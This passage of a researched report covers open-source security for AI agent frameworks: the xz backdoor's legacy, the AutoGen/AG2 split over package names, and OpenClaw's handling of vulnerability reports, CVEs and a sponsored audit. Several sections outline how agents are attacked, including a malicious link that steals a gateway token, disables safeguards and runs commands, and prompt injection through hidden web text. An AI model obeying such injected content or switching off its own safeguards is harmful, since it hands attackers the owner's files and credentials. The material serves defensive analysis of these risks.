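The project still depends heavily on one person, Collin. A mirrored copy of the xz home page from March 2025 describes releases signed with his key. He opened a donation account in January 2025, ten months after the attack. In March 2026 the project fixed a flaw present in every version since 5.0.0, which the company Cantina had found with an AI agent (XZ Utils, 2026). Copies of the backdoor remained elsewhere after it was removed from xz. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found it in at least 35 ready-made software images on Docker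 Hub. Some were from Debian, whose developers left them up as historical builds.

The Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, issued a joint warning in April 2024. People with little history in one OpenJS project had written to ask for maintainer status. The foundations told maintainers to watch for "friendly yet aggressive and persistent pursuit" of that status, for unknown accounts that vouch for one another, and for patches containing binary files. They also recommended having a second developer review changes and limiting who can publish.

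This advice fits Kumar and Ens better than it fits Tan, who was patient and did the work. It would have helped Collin mainly by making him wonder why strangers were campaigning on Tan's behalf. But an honest volunteer who keeps asking for access looks much like an attacker. If maintainers become warier after xz, more people who try to rescue abandoned projects will fail to get repository access, and more projects will stay with a truck factor of one.

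### The same attack on an agent framework

Distributions protected most xz users from the backdoor. In the nearly five weeks between the release of 5.6.0 and Freund's public report, it hardly got beyond test versions of operating systems. OpenClaw's ordinary users don't have this protection because they update straight from npm's "latest" channel, so a backdoor that went undetected there for five weeks could expose a large share of them.

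Backdooring an agent framework would also be easier. Tan had to get from a compression library into an SSH server through a third program without crashing any of them. An agent framework already runs shell commands and holds its owner's credentials, so a few lines of code in the right place would be enough.

More people watch a popular agent framework than ever watched xz, which should make it harder to hide malicious code in the repository. Their attention helps less when the code is only in the published package, as event-stream's users discovered. The delay Freund noticed would also be easy to miss in an agent. An extra half second stands out in a login that normally takes a third of a second, but an agent often waits much longer than that for a model's answer and connects to outside services all day.

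Kumar and Ens could put pressure on Collin because patches really did sit on the list for weeks. A project that merges patches within hours gives such accounts less to complain about. But a maintainer who handles dozens of changes a day has little time for each, and is more likely to approve one from a familiar name without checking it closely.

Coding agents make it easier to become a familiar contributor. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers learn to trust contributors through past interactions, the quality of their code, their responsiveness and their knowledge of the field. Tan took two years to earn trust in these ways. In minutes, a coding agent can now produce the kind of small tests, documentation fixes and clean-ups that fill Collin's review notes, and it can do so under several names and for many projects at once.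 Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* warns that AI could make attacks like Tan's common. Zhang and colleagues found that many early contributors to agent frameworks never returned, so an account that keeps coming back with useful patches would soon look like an obvious candidate for promotion.

Even with agents, an attacker has to wait if a project grants maintainer rights only after a year, and has to turn up if the maintainers want to meet people first. Both rules would also slow down honest newcomers, and a young project short of maintainers may not be able to accept that delay.

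### Rules for AI-assisted contributions

Many projects have started to write rules for code that contributors produce with AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that 83.3% of the policies they examined in popular projects permit or encourage it and 14.9% forbid it. Projects had already revised half of the dedicated policy files, partly to tighten quality controls and make a human accountable for each change. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 51% of policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI and 74% explicitly require human involvement. The wording is often vague. For example, Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, asks contributors to disclose when AI wrote "a significant portion" of the code, without defining "significant".

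Gao and colleagues audited 50 GitHub repositories, with 23,237 pull requests and 19,884 issues (bug reports and requests), to see how such rules work in practice. Many had general contribution rules and instructions for coding agents, but none had a project-wide system that sorted AI-assisted changes by risk, specified the evidence a contributor must supply, and set a clear point for maintainers to check it.

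They propose a file in the repository that does these things, and they tested it with 15 reviewers. With materials based on the file, the reviewers identified a change's exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without them. The materials can include a summary of the risky areas a change touches, so part of the gain may come from reviewers finding the answer in that summary. Agents can write contributions much faster than maintainers can check them, and the proposal addresses this by moving some of the preparation to the contributor.

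None of these rules would have hindered Tan much. A dishonest contributor can hide AI use, and disclosing it doesn't show what the contributor intends. Under Gao and colleagues' system, contributors supply test results and, for riskier changes, accept responsibility in writing. Tan would readily have done both. The system's prototype treats changes to tests as medium risk. Tan added the altered build script while packaging the release, so it never appeared in a contribution.

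The script would have been covered by a rule that an automated system must build every release from the visible source and someone other than the author must approve it. Tan would then have had to put the whole attack in the repository and get the script past Collin and anyone else who read it.

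## The AutoGen split and who controls a project's name

Careful review and automated builds protect users as long as everyone agrees who is entitled to publish a release. In late 2024 the developers of AutoGen, a framework in which several agents exchange messages to work through a task, stopped agreeing on this. One AutoGen agent might write code while another checks and corrects it. The framework's founders include Chi Wang, then at Microsoft Research, and Qingyun Wu of Penn State University. Saplin, in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* (2024), recounts that some of the original creators left Microsoft's project and forked it in September, then moved the fork to a new repository in November and named it AG2.

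AG2 announced on 11 November, "We are evolving AutoGen into AG2!" and invited developers from every organisation to join. Microsoft replied three days later that its own repository was still the official one and that AutoGen's development would continue there. Users now had two projects, each presented as the continuation of the software they were running.

### What each side kept

Microsoft kept the repository, while AG2 had the names pyautogen and autogen on PyPI, the Python package registry, and the Discord server where users asked for help. Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) said that the company's developers had lost administrator access to pyautogen and that many of them could no longer read or post on the Discord server. The AutoGen FAQ attributed the loss of package access to a change of ownership "done without our involvement". Microsoft set up a new Discord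 server and, from version 0.2.36, published AutoGen under the new name autogen-agentchat.

Wu explained the move in Forward Future's *Agents in Action*, saying that big corporations have their own priorities, which can slow a project down or steer it away from what its community needs. By then Wang was working at Google DeepMind, and AG2 described itself as a volunteer project with open governance.

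Microsoft thanked the two founders in its reply, *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks*, but pointed to hundreds of other contributors and to more than 20 Microsoft employees who had spent some or all of their time on the project over the previous year. Two employees were blunter in the comments under Saplin's article. Marc Sweet, one of the architects of AutoGen's next version, accused a former colleague of "unilaterally implying" that AG2 was Microsoft's official project. Gagan Bansal, second author of the AutoGen research paper, objected to the phrase "original creators" because only some of the creators had gone to AG2 and only one full-time employee had left the team.

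These descriptions are compatible, since the founders led the fork and most of the team stayed. Neither fact settles who should have had the package. PyPI gives publishing rights to individual accounts, and any owner of a package can remove the other owners. A company can therefore pay twenty people to work on a framework and still lose control of its package name.

### What an ordinary update installed

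A user who had version 0.2.35 of pyautogen and ran the standard upgrade command in mid-November 2024 would have received AG2. The installer, pip, looks up the name on PyPI and fetches the highest version that the user's settings allow, which was AG2's. It doesn't check which repository the code came from. The fork's developers had already published 0.3.0 and 0.3.1 as pyautogen before a package called ag2 existed.

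The user might not have noticed the switch. AG2's *Install the correct package* explains that the same line, "import autogen", loads the framework whichever of the three names the user installed. The agent would have kept running, with the same files and credentials, on code from a group its operator had never chosen. AG2 was a genuine project run by people who knew the code well, and the switch isn't known to have harmed anyone. But a hostile owner of the name could have delivered a backdoor the same way, and a clean repository at Microsoft would not have prevented it.

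A cautious user could have pinned the package by telling pip to stay within the 0.2 series. This would have kept out AG2's code, but also Microsoft's later fixes, which now came under a different name.

The name pyautogen changed hands again in 2025. In the code change *Setup publishing for pyautogen package*, Microsoft's developers wrote that they had "regained admin access", without explaining how. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *pyautogen*, dates their release, 0.10.0, to 15 July 2025. The release is a nearly empty proxy package that makes pip install autogen-agentchat. By then, Microsoft had rewritten AutoGen in a way that broke compatibility with older programs. Because 0.10.0 is higher than AG2's 0.9, pip treated Microsoft's rewrite as the next version of AG2's framework. In October 2025 AG2 released its own 0.10.0, under the name ag2, so that number now refers to two unrelated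 releases.

### Both projects in 2026

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it would merge AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, its other agent toolkit, into the Microsoft Agent Framework. The maintainer Eric Zhu promised in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* that AutoGen would still receive critical bug fixes and security patches, but no significant new features. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the successor on 3 April, with a commitment to long-term support and tools to help AutoGen users migrate. A 2026 copy of AutoGen's README, the introductory page of its repository, describes the project as "community managed going forward". This is a weaker assurance than Zhu's, because no employer can tell a community to fix something.

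AG2 went through a similar change. Its promotional article *Beyond AutoGen* had recommended AG2 to AutoGen users partly for its "full backward compatibility", in contrast to Microsoft's rewrites. On 27 July 2026 AG2 released a redesigned version 1.0, which no longer supports "import autogen". Wang and Wu (2026) warn in *ag2 1.3.4* that the new version is not a drop-in upgrade. The older framework continues as AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*.

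| Name on PyPI | What it installed in mid-November 2024 | What it installs in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pyautogen | AG2 | Microsoft's AutoGen, through a proxy |
| autogen | AG2 | AG2 Classic |
| ag2 | AG2 | AG2's redesigned framework |
| autogen-agentchat | Microsoft's AutoGen | Microsoft's AutoGen |
| agent-framework | Not yet launched | Microsoft's successor to AutoGen |

Someone following a tutorial from early 2024 would probably type the first name in the table and get a framework the tutorial doesn't describe. Microsoft seems to have become more careful about names, and registering one before anybody needs it takes almost no effort. PyPI's *AutoGen Developers* page lists 30 packages under the team's account, including three whose only description is "coming soon".

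### OpenClaw's three names

OpenClaw lost its original name, Clawdbot, because of a legal objection from Anthropic, and nobody had to leave the project. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Changing an account's name on GitHub or X frees the old one for anyone to claim. He wrote on X that he had botched the change on GitHub and that cryptocurrency promoters had taken the old X name. They used it to advertise a token unrelated to him.

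He prepared more thoroughly for the change to OpenClaw three days later. According to the renaming announcement, the preparation included a trademark search, domains bought in advance and code to migrate existing installations.

A stolen X account can fool people who read its posts, while a stolen package name can affect computers without anyone reading a message. An old install script still uses the old package name, and the computer running it will install whatever the name's current owner has published. Keeping the old name indefinitely and using it to forward people to the new one, as Microsoft did with pyautogen, is safer than deleting the package, because PyPI lets any other user register a deleted package's name.

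### Why projects split, and whether fixes follow

In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) identified 15,306 "hard forks" on GitHub, copies that had become separate projects, and interviewed 18 people who owned such a fork or the original project. Many of these forks began as ordinary working copies rather than planned rivals, often because the original was inactive or its maintainers didn't want a change that the copy's owner needed, and diverged later. Developers used to see forks as a threat to a community, but the interviewees mostly saw them as harmless alternatives to the original. AutoGen's split was closer to the older kind of fork, with two groups competing for the same users and name.

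Even friendly forks seldom exchange code. *Reuse and Maintenance Practices among Divergent Forks in Three Software Ecosystems* (Businge, Openja and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 8,000 families of related projects, nearly all of them JavaScript packages on npm, and found that few changes passed between a project and its forks.

Some of the best evidence on how security fixes reach forks comes from cryptocurrencies, many of which started as copies of Bitcoin's or Ethereum's code. *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used security patches from Bitcoin and Ethereum to search 16 forks for code that still had the old flaws, and found 101 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 13 of them. Bitcoin's forks mostly took more than 200 days to release a patch, and Ethereum's about 100. The study doesn't give the share of all fixes that reach forks, and nobody seems to have measured this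 for agent frameworks. But a flaw in a cryptocurrency can cost its users money directly, so its developers have an unusually strong reason to keep up with fixes. Agent framework forks maintained by a handful of volunteers may well do worse.

### One flaw in four copies

In an invented case set in November 2024, AutoGen 0.2 has a flaw that lets a web page instruct an agent to overwrite any file on the computer. Every copy made before the fix contains this flaw. A researcher reports the flaw privately to Ana, who works on AutoGen at Microsoft.

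| Copy | Who has to act | Fix ready | How it reaches users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen 0.2 | Ana | Day 5 | An update to autogen-agentchat |
| Microsoft's rewrite | Bo, who must check whether the new code has the same fault | Day 8 | The next test release |
| AG2 | Chen | Day 12 | An update to ag2, autogen or pyautogen |
| A bank's private copy, made in June | Dee | Day 40 | The bank's own release process |

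If Ana publishes an advisory on day 5, attackers can use it against AG2's users for a week and against the bank for five weeks. If she warns Chen first and waits until day 12, her own users may stay exposed longer, and she has to trust a competitor with the details. Releasing the fix without an advisory doesn't solve this, because the changed lines are public and a capable model can work out the flaw from them. She can't warn Dee, because she doesn't know the bank's copy exists.

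Users may also miss the warning. Security scanners generally compare the names and versions of installed packages with those in an advisory. If Ana's advisory lists only autogen-agentchat, a scanner will report nothing to a user who installed the same faulty code as pyautogen. The user who pinned pyautogen to the 0.2 series gets no fix, because Ana can't publish under that name and the pin excludes the version number of Chen's fix.

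A coding agent could port the patch to all four copies in an afternoon, but someone responsible for each copy still has to hear about the flaw, test the change and publish it. Companies that sell products built on their own copies of OpenClaw have to do the same whenever OpenClaw releases a fix.

### When a fork is the remedy

Forks are nevertheless the strongest protection that an open-source licence gives users against a maintainer who fails them. If a maintainer ignores vulnerability reports, anyone can copy the code, fix it and offer the result, without asking permission or going to court. The possibility alone gives a maintainer some reason to listen. People who built on AutoGen's original design in 2023, for example, could still get a maintained version in 2026. AG2 published one under the name autogen on 30 June, long after Microsoft had moved its effort to two successive redesigns.

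Unlike most forks, AG2 started with the old package names and so with the old users. Microsoft was still working on AutoGen and objected within days. If Microsoft had abandoned the project, this would have been a rescue, and a better one than the 2019 survey's rescuers managed when they couldn't get into the original repository. PyPI's policy for transferring abandoned names, PEP 541, requires, among other things, that the owner can't be reached and hasn't released anything for a year. AutoGen met neither condition in November 2024. A rule of this kind is a reasonable way to tell a rescue from a takeover, but PyPI applies it only when somebody asks for a name, not when one existing owner removes another.

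An ordinary fork has to persuade users to change the name they install, and many never do. pepy.tech's figures for a recent quarter of 2026 show how slowly people move even when the name stays the same:

| Version of pyautogen | Who wrote the code | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3.0 | AG2's founders and contributors | 31.4% |
| 0.9 | AG2 | 18.0% |
| 0.10.0 | Microsoft | 12.8% |
| 0.2.29 | The undivided project | 6.4% |
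| 0.5.3 | AG2 | 4.9% |

Many of these downloads come from automated systems that reinstall the same software every day, so they don't show how many people use it. Still, the most downloaded version is about two years old, and only about one download in eight is of the current one. Most of the rest probably come from projects that pinned a version and forgot about it. If someone finds a serious flaw in 0.3.0, the people who wrote it can no longer publish a fix under that name. Microsoft can, but it would have to repair a competitor's code, and a project pinned to exactly 0.3.0 wouldn't get the fix until its operator changed the pin.

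## How OpenClaw handles vulnerability reports

OpenClaw has remained a single project, so anyone who finds a flaw in it knows whom to tell. In early 2026, its maintainers received hundreds of reports. They had to fix the real flaws quickly and reject the rest, which meant deciding what counts as a flaw in a program whose purpose is to run commands on its owner's computer.

### One flaw from discovery to public notice

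In late January 2026 the security company depthfirst ran its automated code-analysis system on OpenClaw. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes a flaw in the control page, where owners manage their agents in a browser. A link could give this page a new gateway address. The page then connected to that address without asking and sent it the owner's token, the secret that gives access to the gateway. Each step looked harmless alone, but together they let an attacker collect the token of anyone who opened a malicious link.

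Most people run the gateway on their own computer, where outsiders can't reach it even with a stolen token. A researcher at depthfirst found a way around this. The gateway didn't check which website a connection came from, so if a victim just visited a malicious page, the page could connect through their browser, turn off OpenClaw's safeguards and run any command.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by making the control page ask the user before it connects to a new gateway. They released the fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). depthfirst published its account of the flaw on 1 February. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared the same day with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*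 (2026) urged users to update and reported no confirmed widespread exploitation.

Coordinated disclosure rarely goes much better than this, but operators still had little time to update. The fix came out on a Friday and depthfirst published its step-by-step account that Sunday, so an operator who took the weekend off came back to a vulnerable agent and public instructions for attacking it. Waiting longer was also risky, because a second person had already found and reported the same flaw, and a third might have exploited it without reporting it. A token stolen before the update might still work afterward, so depthfirst advised anyone who suspected a leak to replace theirs.

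### Who assigns the CVE number

A maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub without anyone's permission, but a CVE number has to come from an authorised body, called a CVE numbering authority. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, assigned the number for depthfirst's flaw. That was unusual for OpenClaw. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a scathing blog post, counts 413 CVE records that named OpenClaw on 6 May. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, had assigned 376 of them, GitHub 34 and MITRE 3. (Pirch and colleagues' figure of just over 100, also from May, probably comes from a narrower count.)

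Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories on GitHub within about three weeks, most of them without CVE numbers. Customers of VulnCheck, a CVE numbering authority, were asking for numbers, so the company told the other authorities that it wanted to handle 170 of the advisories. It also wrote to two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage, thanks". MITRE turned down the bulk request because the procedure is for individual vulnerabilities. By May, VulnCheck had assigned CVE numbers to hundreds of OpenClaw flaws by other routes.

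GCVE's *CVE-2026-28475* and *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), two entries in a public vulnerability database, show that a CVE number could come about three weeks after the fix.

| Flaw | Fix released | CVE published | Gap | Assigned by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-25253 | 30 January | 1 February | 2 days | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-28475 | About 13 February | 5 March | About 20 days | VulnCheck |
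| CVE-2026-41333 | 31 March | 23 April | 23 days | VulnCheck |

The February date comes from the version number, 2026.2.13. Other flaws reached the US National Vulnerability Database faster. According to flyingpenguin, 11 of the CVE numbers that arrived there on 28 April were for advisories three or four days old.

Security experts disagree about how much the gap matters. Gooding quotes Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads a security research team in Luxembourg, asking why a flaw needs a CVE number when GitHub already has a documented, accessible advisory. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore would also like people to rely less on CVEs, but he knows many organisations that ignore anything without one. Most companies' scanners and patch-management tools look for CVEs, so a scanner may report nothing during those three weeks, while attackers can study the fix in the public repository.

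GitHub's own alerts have a similar gap, because they cover only advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. Gooding cites researchers who found 213,000 unreviewed advisories in April 2024. At the pace of review they measured, fewer than six a day, clearing the backlog would take about 95 years.

OpenClaw's maintainers had already published the flaws and saw no need for a second identifier. No one was obliged to provide users with CVE numbers, but users got them because VulnCheck's paying customers wanted them.

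### Twelve reports a day

In OpenClaw's post on its security work, Steinberger counts 1,309 "advisories" from 10 January to 30 April 2026. GitHub files each private report as a draft advisory, so this is the number of reports received. Most of them never became public notices.

| | All reports | Labelled "critical" | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published | 535 | 14 | 521 |
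| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 | 651 |
| Neither | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Share closed as invalid | 57% | 87% | 54% |

Over 111 days, this averages almost 12 reports a day, nearly 7 of them invalid. The pace was higher at times. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from the same spring, Steinberger put it at 16.6 a day for 1,142 reports. His figures cover about 69 days, so he presumably left out the quieter weeks at the start.

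Steinberger doesn't say how long it takes to reject a report. If the average is 20 minutes, rejecting the 746 invalid ones took about 249 hours, or roughly six working weeks. At five minutes each, it took about 62 hours. At an hour each, it took 746 hours, over a hundred more than one full-time person would have worked in the whole period.

Some of these reports probably took a minute to review, such as Steinberger's examples "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things". A report that cites real functions and describes a plausible attack takes longer because somebody has to test the attack. The maintainers use an AI skill to help. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *security-triage* (2026) describes how the skill checks an advisory against the project's releases and code changes and helps the maintainer copy a reply. But Steinberger said in his talk that people still have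 to inspect the reports carefully because they can't yet trust automated systems to settle every case, so twenty minutes per report may be too low an estimate.

He also argues that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. The table seems to support him, though the 87% may exaggerate the effect. If a maintainer lowers the rating of a real but overstated flaw before publishing it, that flaw drops out of the "critical" column, while the worthless reports stay there. A flaw's severity can also depend on which version of the standard scoring system is used. CVE-2026-41333, which made it easier to guess weak passwords, scores 6.3 (medium) under version 4 and 3.7 (low) under version 3.1.

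The 535 published flaws deserve at least as much attention as the 746 rejected reports. They amount to nearly five a day. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports 295 notices mentioning language-model components in GitHub's central advisory database between January 2025 and January 2026, spread over 133 packages. That database omits some notices that appear on projects' own pages, but flyingpenguin found 113 for OpenClaw in it. In its first five months or so, OpenClaw had more than a third as many notices there as the paper reports for the whole field in about a year.

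Steinberger says that incoming reports have dropped significantly as the maintainers have hardened the system. Published advisories also fell after a peak in late February. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) studied 470 advisories and found three waves, with about 4 a day in the first half of February, more than 12 a day in the second half, and 5 a day from March to mid-April. The fall could be due to better code or to fading interest among researchers.

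Maintainers also can't save time by rejecting every AI-generated report. The security company AISLE credits its AI system with 15 of the first 73 advisories that OpenClaw published. Of those 15, one was critical and nine were high severity. depthfirst's discovery also began with an automated scan.

### SECURITY.md and one trusted person per agent

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks people who report a flaw to include steps to reproduce it, a demonstration of the harm and advice on fixing it. The maintainers put incomplete reports at the back of the queue because they receive so many AI-generated scanner findings. They don't pay for reports. The OpenClaw policy of 8 February calls the project "a labor of love" with no budget for such payments, and asks people who want to help to send code.

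Steinberger wanted the file to be "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", used to tell real flaws from intended behavior. The file makes this distinction with a trust model, which defines who may do what. Each agent has one trusted operator. Anyone with valid access to the gateway counts as that operator and may do everything the gateway can do. A report therefore has to show that someone can gain power the operator never gave them.

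Suppose Ana runs an OpenClaw gateway and gives her colleague Bo the password. Bo reads Ana's conversations with the agent and reports this as a vulnerability. The maintainers will close the report, because Ana made Bo a trusted operator when she shared the password. If Bo had got in without the password, he would have found a vulnerability.

| What the report shows | How the maintainers treat it | Reason |
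| --- | --- | --- |
| A website steals the owner's token | Vulnerability | A stranger gains the operator's power |
| The agent changes settings reserved for the operator | Vulnerability | The language model isn't a trusted party |
| Hidden text on a web page misleads the agent | Closed, unless it also gets past a safeguard | Prompt injection alone is out of scope |
| One user of a shared gateway reads another's chats | Closed | Both count as trusted operators |
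| An installed plugin reads private files | Closed | Installing a plugin means trusting it |
| A gateway is open to the public internet | Closed | Public exposure is out of scope |

OpenClaw's trust model has loosened as the project has moved towards business customers. In May, its documentation assumed a single user. By September, OpenClaw also supported "a mutually trusting team" on one gateway. In that version, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access) can by default read and search every user's conversations on the gateway. A web page that tricks one user's agent into misusing this access could therefore expose other users' conversations. The maintainers would not accept a vulnerability report about this default alone.

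### A judge in his own case

The obvious objection is that a maintainer who defines what counts as a flaw and then applies the definition to his own code has a conflict of interest, because a narrow definition saves him work and embarrassment.

The file's history gives the objection some support. The February version excluded exposure to the public internet, prompt injection, and using OpenClaw in ways its documentation advises against. Later versions added shared gateways, the behaviour of installed plugins and a list of common false positives. The exclusion for going against the documentation is the easiest to widen, because the maintainers also write the documentation and could put almost any dangerous use out of scope by adding a warning against it.

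The risks that the policy excludes are also large. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* objects that OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted content and powerful actions, but the maintainers would close a report that showed only this. flyingpenguin cites press reports from mid-February of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, 63% of them (about 85,000) without any authentication. Under the policy, none of these unauthenticated installations is evidence of a vulnerability.

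Steinberger replies that people are reporting an agent's ability to run commands as a defect when that is its purpose. Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also gives them its powers, which he calls "the design, not a hidden auth bug". He makes the same complaint about *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper on failures of OpenClaw agents whose guardrails were off. In his view, people who need separation should run separate agents with separate credentials and turn on the sandbox. He adds that the maintainers did harden OpenClaw against threats from multiple users, even though most users never face them and some lost features as a result.

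Much of this is right. Any project that receives a dozen reports a day needs written rules, and publishing them lets a finder check a report before sending it. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, by Trail of Bits, a security company that has since audited OpenClaw, recommends such documents to every maintainer with too many AI-generated reports. Without guidance, models rate everything as critical. The security documentation of PyCA, a group of cryptography projects for Python, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. OpenClaw's rules also sometimes count against its maintainers, as when the maintainers rated the flaw in the gateway's settings "high".

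The reply is weaker on default settings. When depthfirst described its attack in February, it said that OpenClaw asked the owner by default before running dangerous commands, so the attacker's page first had to turn those prompts off. By September, the maintainers had chosen to turn them off by default for a single operator. If depthfirst was right about the earlier default, a new single-operator installation now starts with the prompts already disabled, as the attacker needed them to be. There may be good reasons for the change, since an agent that constantly asks permission is not very useful, but nobody can challenge it through a vulnerability report.

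Steinberger's judgments of severity also need independent review. In his talk, he played down a remote-execution scare, saying it required people to expose their gateway token against his recommendations. He may have meant a different flaw, but if he meant CVE-2026-25253, his own advisory contradicts him. The advisory, which GitLab reprints, warns that the attack works even on a gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer.

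Outsiders can check the 535 published flaws but not the 746 rejected reports, which stay private unless the finder publishes them. CVE records don't help them check the rejections, because the 170 advisories VulnCheck asked to assign CVE numbers to were ones the maintainers had already accepted. The project could let an outside reviewer reread a random tenth of the rejections, which would take 25 hours at 20 minutes each. If the reviewer agreed with nearly all of them, Steinberger's percentages would be much harder to dispute.

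### Bad reports without a bounty

curl, a program and library for transferring data that a great deal of other software relies on, had the same problem before OpenClaw did. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, in January 2026. According to OpenClaw's post, curl was drowning in reports that sounded technical and cited real functions but contained nothing anyone could exploit. Stenberg called it "death by a thousand slops".

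OpenClaw never had a bounty, yet 57% of its reports were invalid, so ending a bounty removes only one reason to send bad reports. Steinberger thinks people send them to help their careers, since a CVE in a famous project looks good on a CV. He wants the security industry to give more credit for fixing a flaw than for reporting one, which would also help with his complaint that reports rarely include a usable fix. But a maintainer can't change what employers and conference organisers reward.

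AI has made the imbalance worse even when the reports are good. On 22 June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme to help open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits does much of the work, and curl was among the first participants. In the first week, Trail of Bits' engineers used OpenAI's models on 19 projects and found hundreds of bugs. They submitted 64 code changes, of which maintainers had merged 37, and filed 51 public issues, of which 19 had a fix. They reported many more privately. Trail of Bits concludes that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that more effort goes into confirming them, judging their severity, writing patches that maintainers will accept and coordinating disclosure.

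In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits' engineers check the model's findings before they reach maintainers. The engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and often write the fix. The maintainers decide what to accept and when to disclose it. The results suggest that the quality of reports matters more than their number. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged all eight fixes for one batch of private reports within hours. An unnamed maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits rated the programme's reports above any other the project had received this year. Trail of Bits chose that quotation for its own website, but the merged fixes also suggest that the reports were good.

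*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic scanner that sends unreviewed, model-written reports only to projects that opt in. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner, but they have to check the reports themselves, which Trail of Bits does for projects in OpenAI's programme. For a project that already receives 12 reports a day, the extra work could outweigh the benefit of earlier notice.

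### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenClaw itself later joined Patch the Planet. In September 2026 it announced that Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit of its code through the programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities in 27 private advisories. Two were high severity, 16 were medium, 6 were low and none was critical. OpenClaw's developers included the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33.

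Even if the three extra advisories were all mistakes, nearly nine in ten of Trail of Bits' reports were valid, compared with four in ten of the reports that arrived up to April. Trail of Bits' engineers had already done the filtering that OpenClaw's maintainers otherwise do themselves.

The kinds of flaw found in OpenClaw are more worrying than the number. In some cases, permissions didn't carry over correctly from one step of an agent's work to the next. In others, OpenClaw used several internal names for the same thing, or checked one resource and then acted on another. An agent in the middle of a long task could also keep access its operator had withdrawn.

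Suwansathit and colleagues had described the underlying problem in April: OpenClaw makes trust decisions separately in many places instead of enforcing them at one common boundary. For example, each of its 15 connections to messaging services checked senders in its own way, and some relied on details that a sender can change. These connections accounted for 119 of the 470 advisories. flyingpenguin also found that the same authorisation mistakes came back with each new integration.

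A maintainer can fix each reported flaw within a day and still face a similar one in the next integration, because no single fix requires a redesign. Steinberger's main structural response has been to move functions from the core into plugins, so that there is less code to attack in every installation. This helps people who install few plugins. But under the trust model, an installed plugin has the same rights as the rest of the program, so a flaw in a plugin can do as much damage as one in the core.

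OpenAI sponsored the audit and employs Steinberger, so it isn't a neutral party. It gains whether OpenClaw becomes safer or only looks safer. Still, the findings don't read like a whitewash, since they include 24 confirmed flaws. OpenClaw has no budget even for bug reports, so it was unlikely to pay for a large audit itself.

The sponsorship matters more for what the auditors looked at. Under Patch the Planet, engineers check each finding against the project's own documentation and threat model. If they did so here, the audit tested how well OpenClaw enforces its security boundaries, not whether those boundaries are in the right place. Resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the language model, which is the sponsor's product. There is no sign that OpenAI steered the auditors away from prompt injection, and OpenClaw's maintainers had already ruled it out of scope, on its own, months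 before the programme existed.

A different sponsor could pay for the missing half of the audit, which would start from what an ordinary user expects and count a successful prompt injection as a finding, no matter whose model is at fault. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would have a reason to want this, since its customers will blame it when an agent leaks their email. OpenAI can end its support whenever it likes, and OpenClaw's users have no contract that entitles them to another audit.

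## OpenClaw's releases and its foundation, compared with Langflow

The fixes from the Trail of Bits audit protect only people who install them, and people install updates more readily if the last one didn't break anything. Until the spring of 2026, Steinberger did most of the work of preparing OpenClaw's updates.

### When one person published OpenClaw

As of March 2026, OpenClaw's *Release Checklist* (2025) starts when "the operator says 'release'". Whoever follows the list, apparently a coding agent, then begins the preliminary checks and asks questions only if something blocks them. Some of the secrets used for releases were on the operator's own computer. The checklist points to a personal settings file and, as a fallback, to a Dropbox backup folder containing the signing keys for the Mac app. Macs use signatures made with these keys to recognise an update as genuine, so someone who broke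 into one person's cloud storage might have obtained part of what is needed to distribute a fake update.

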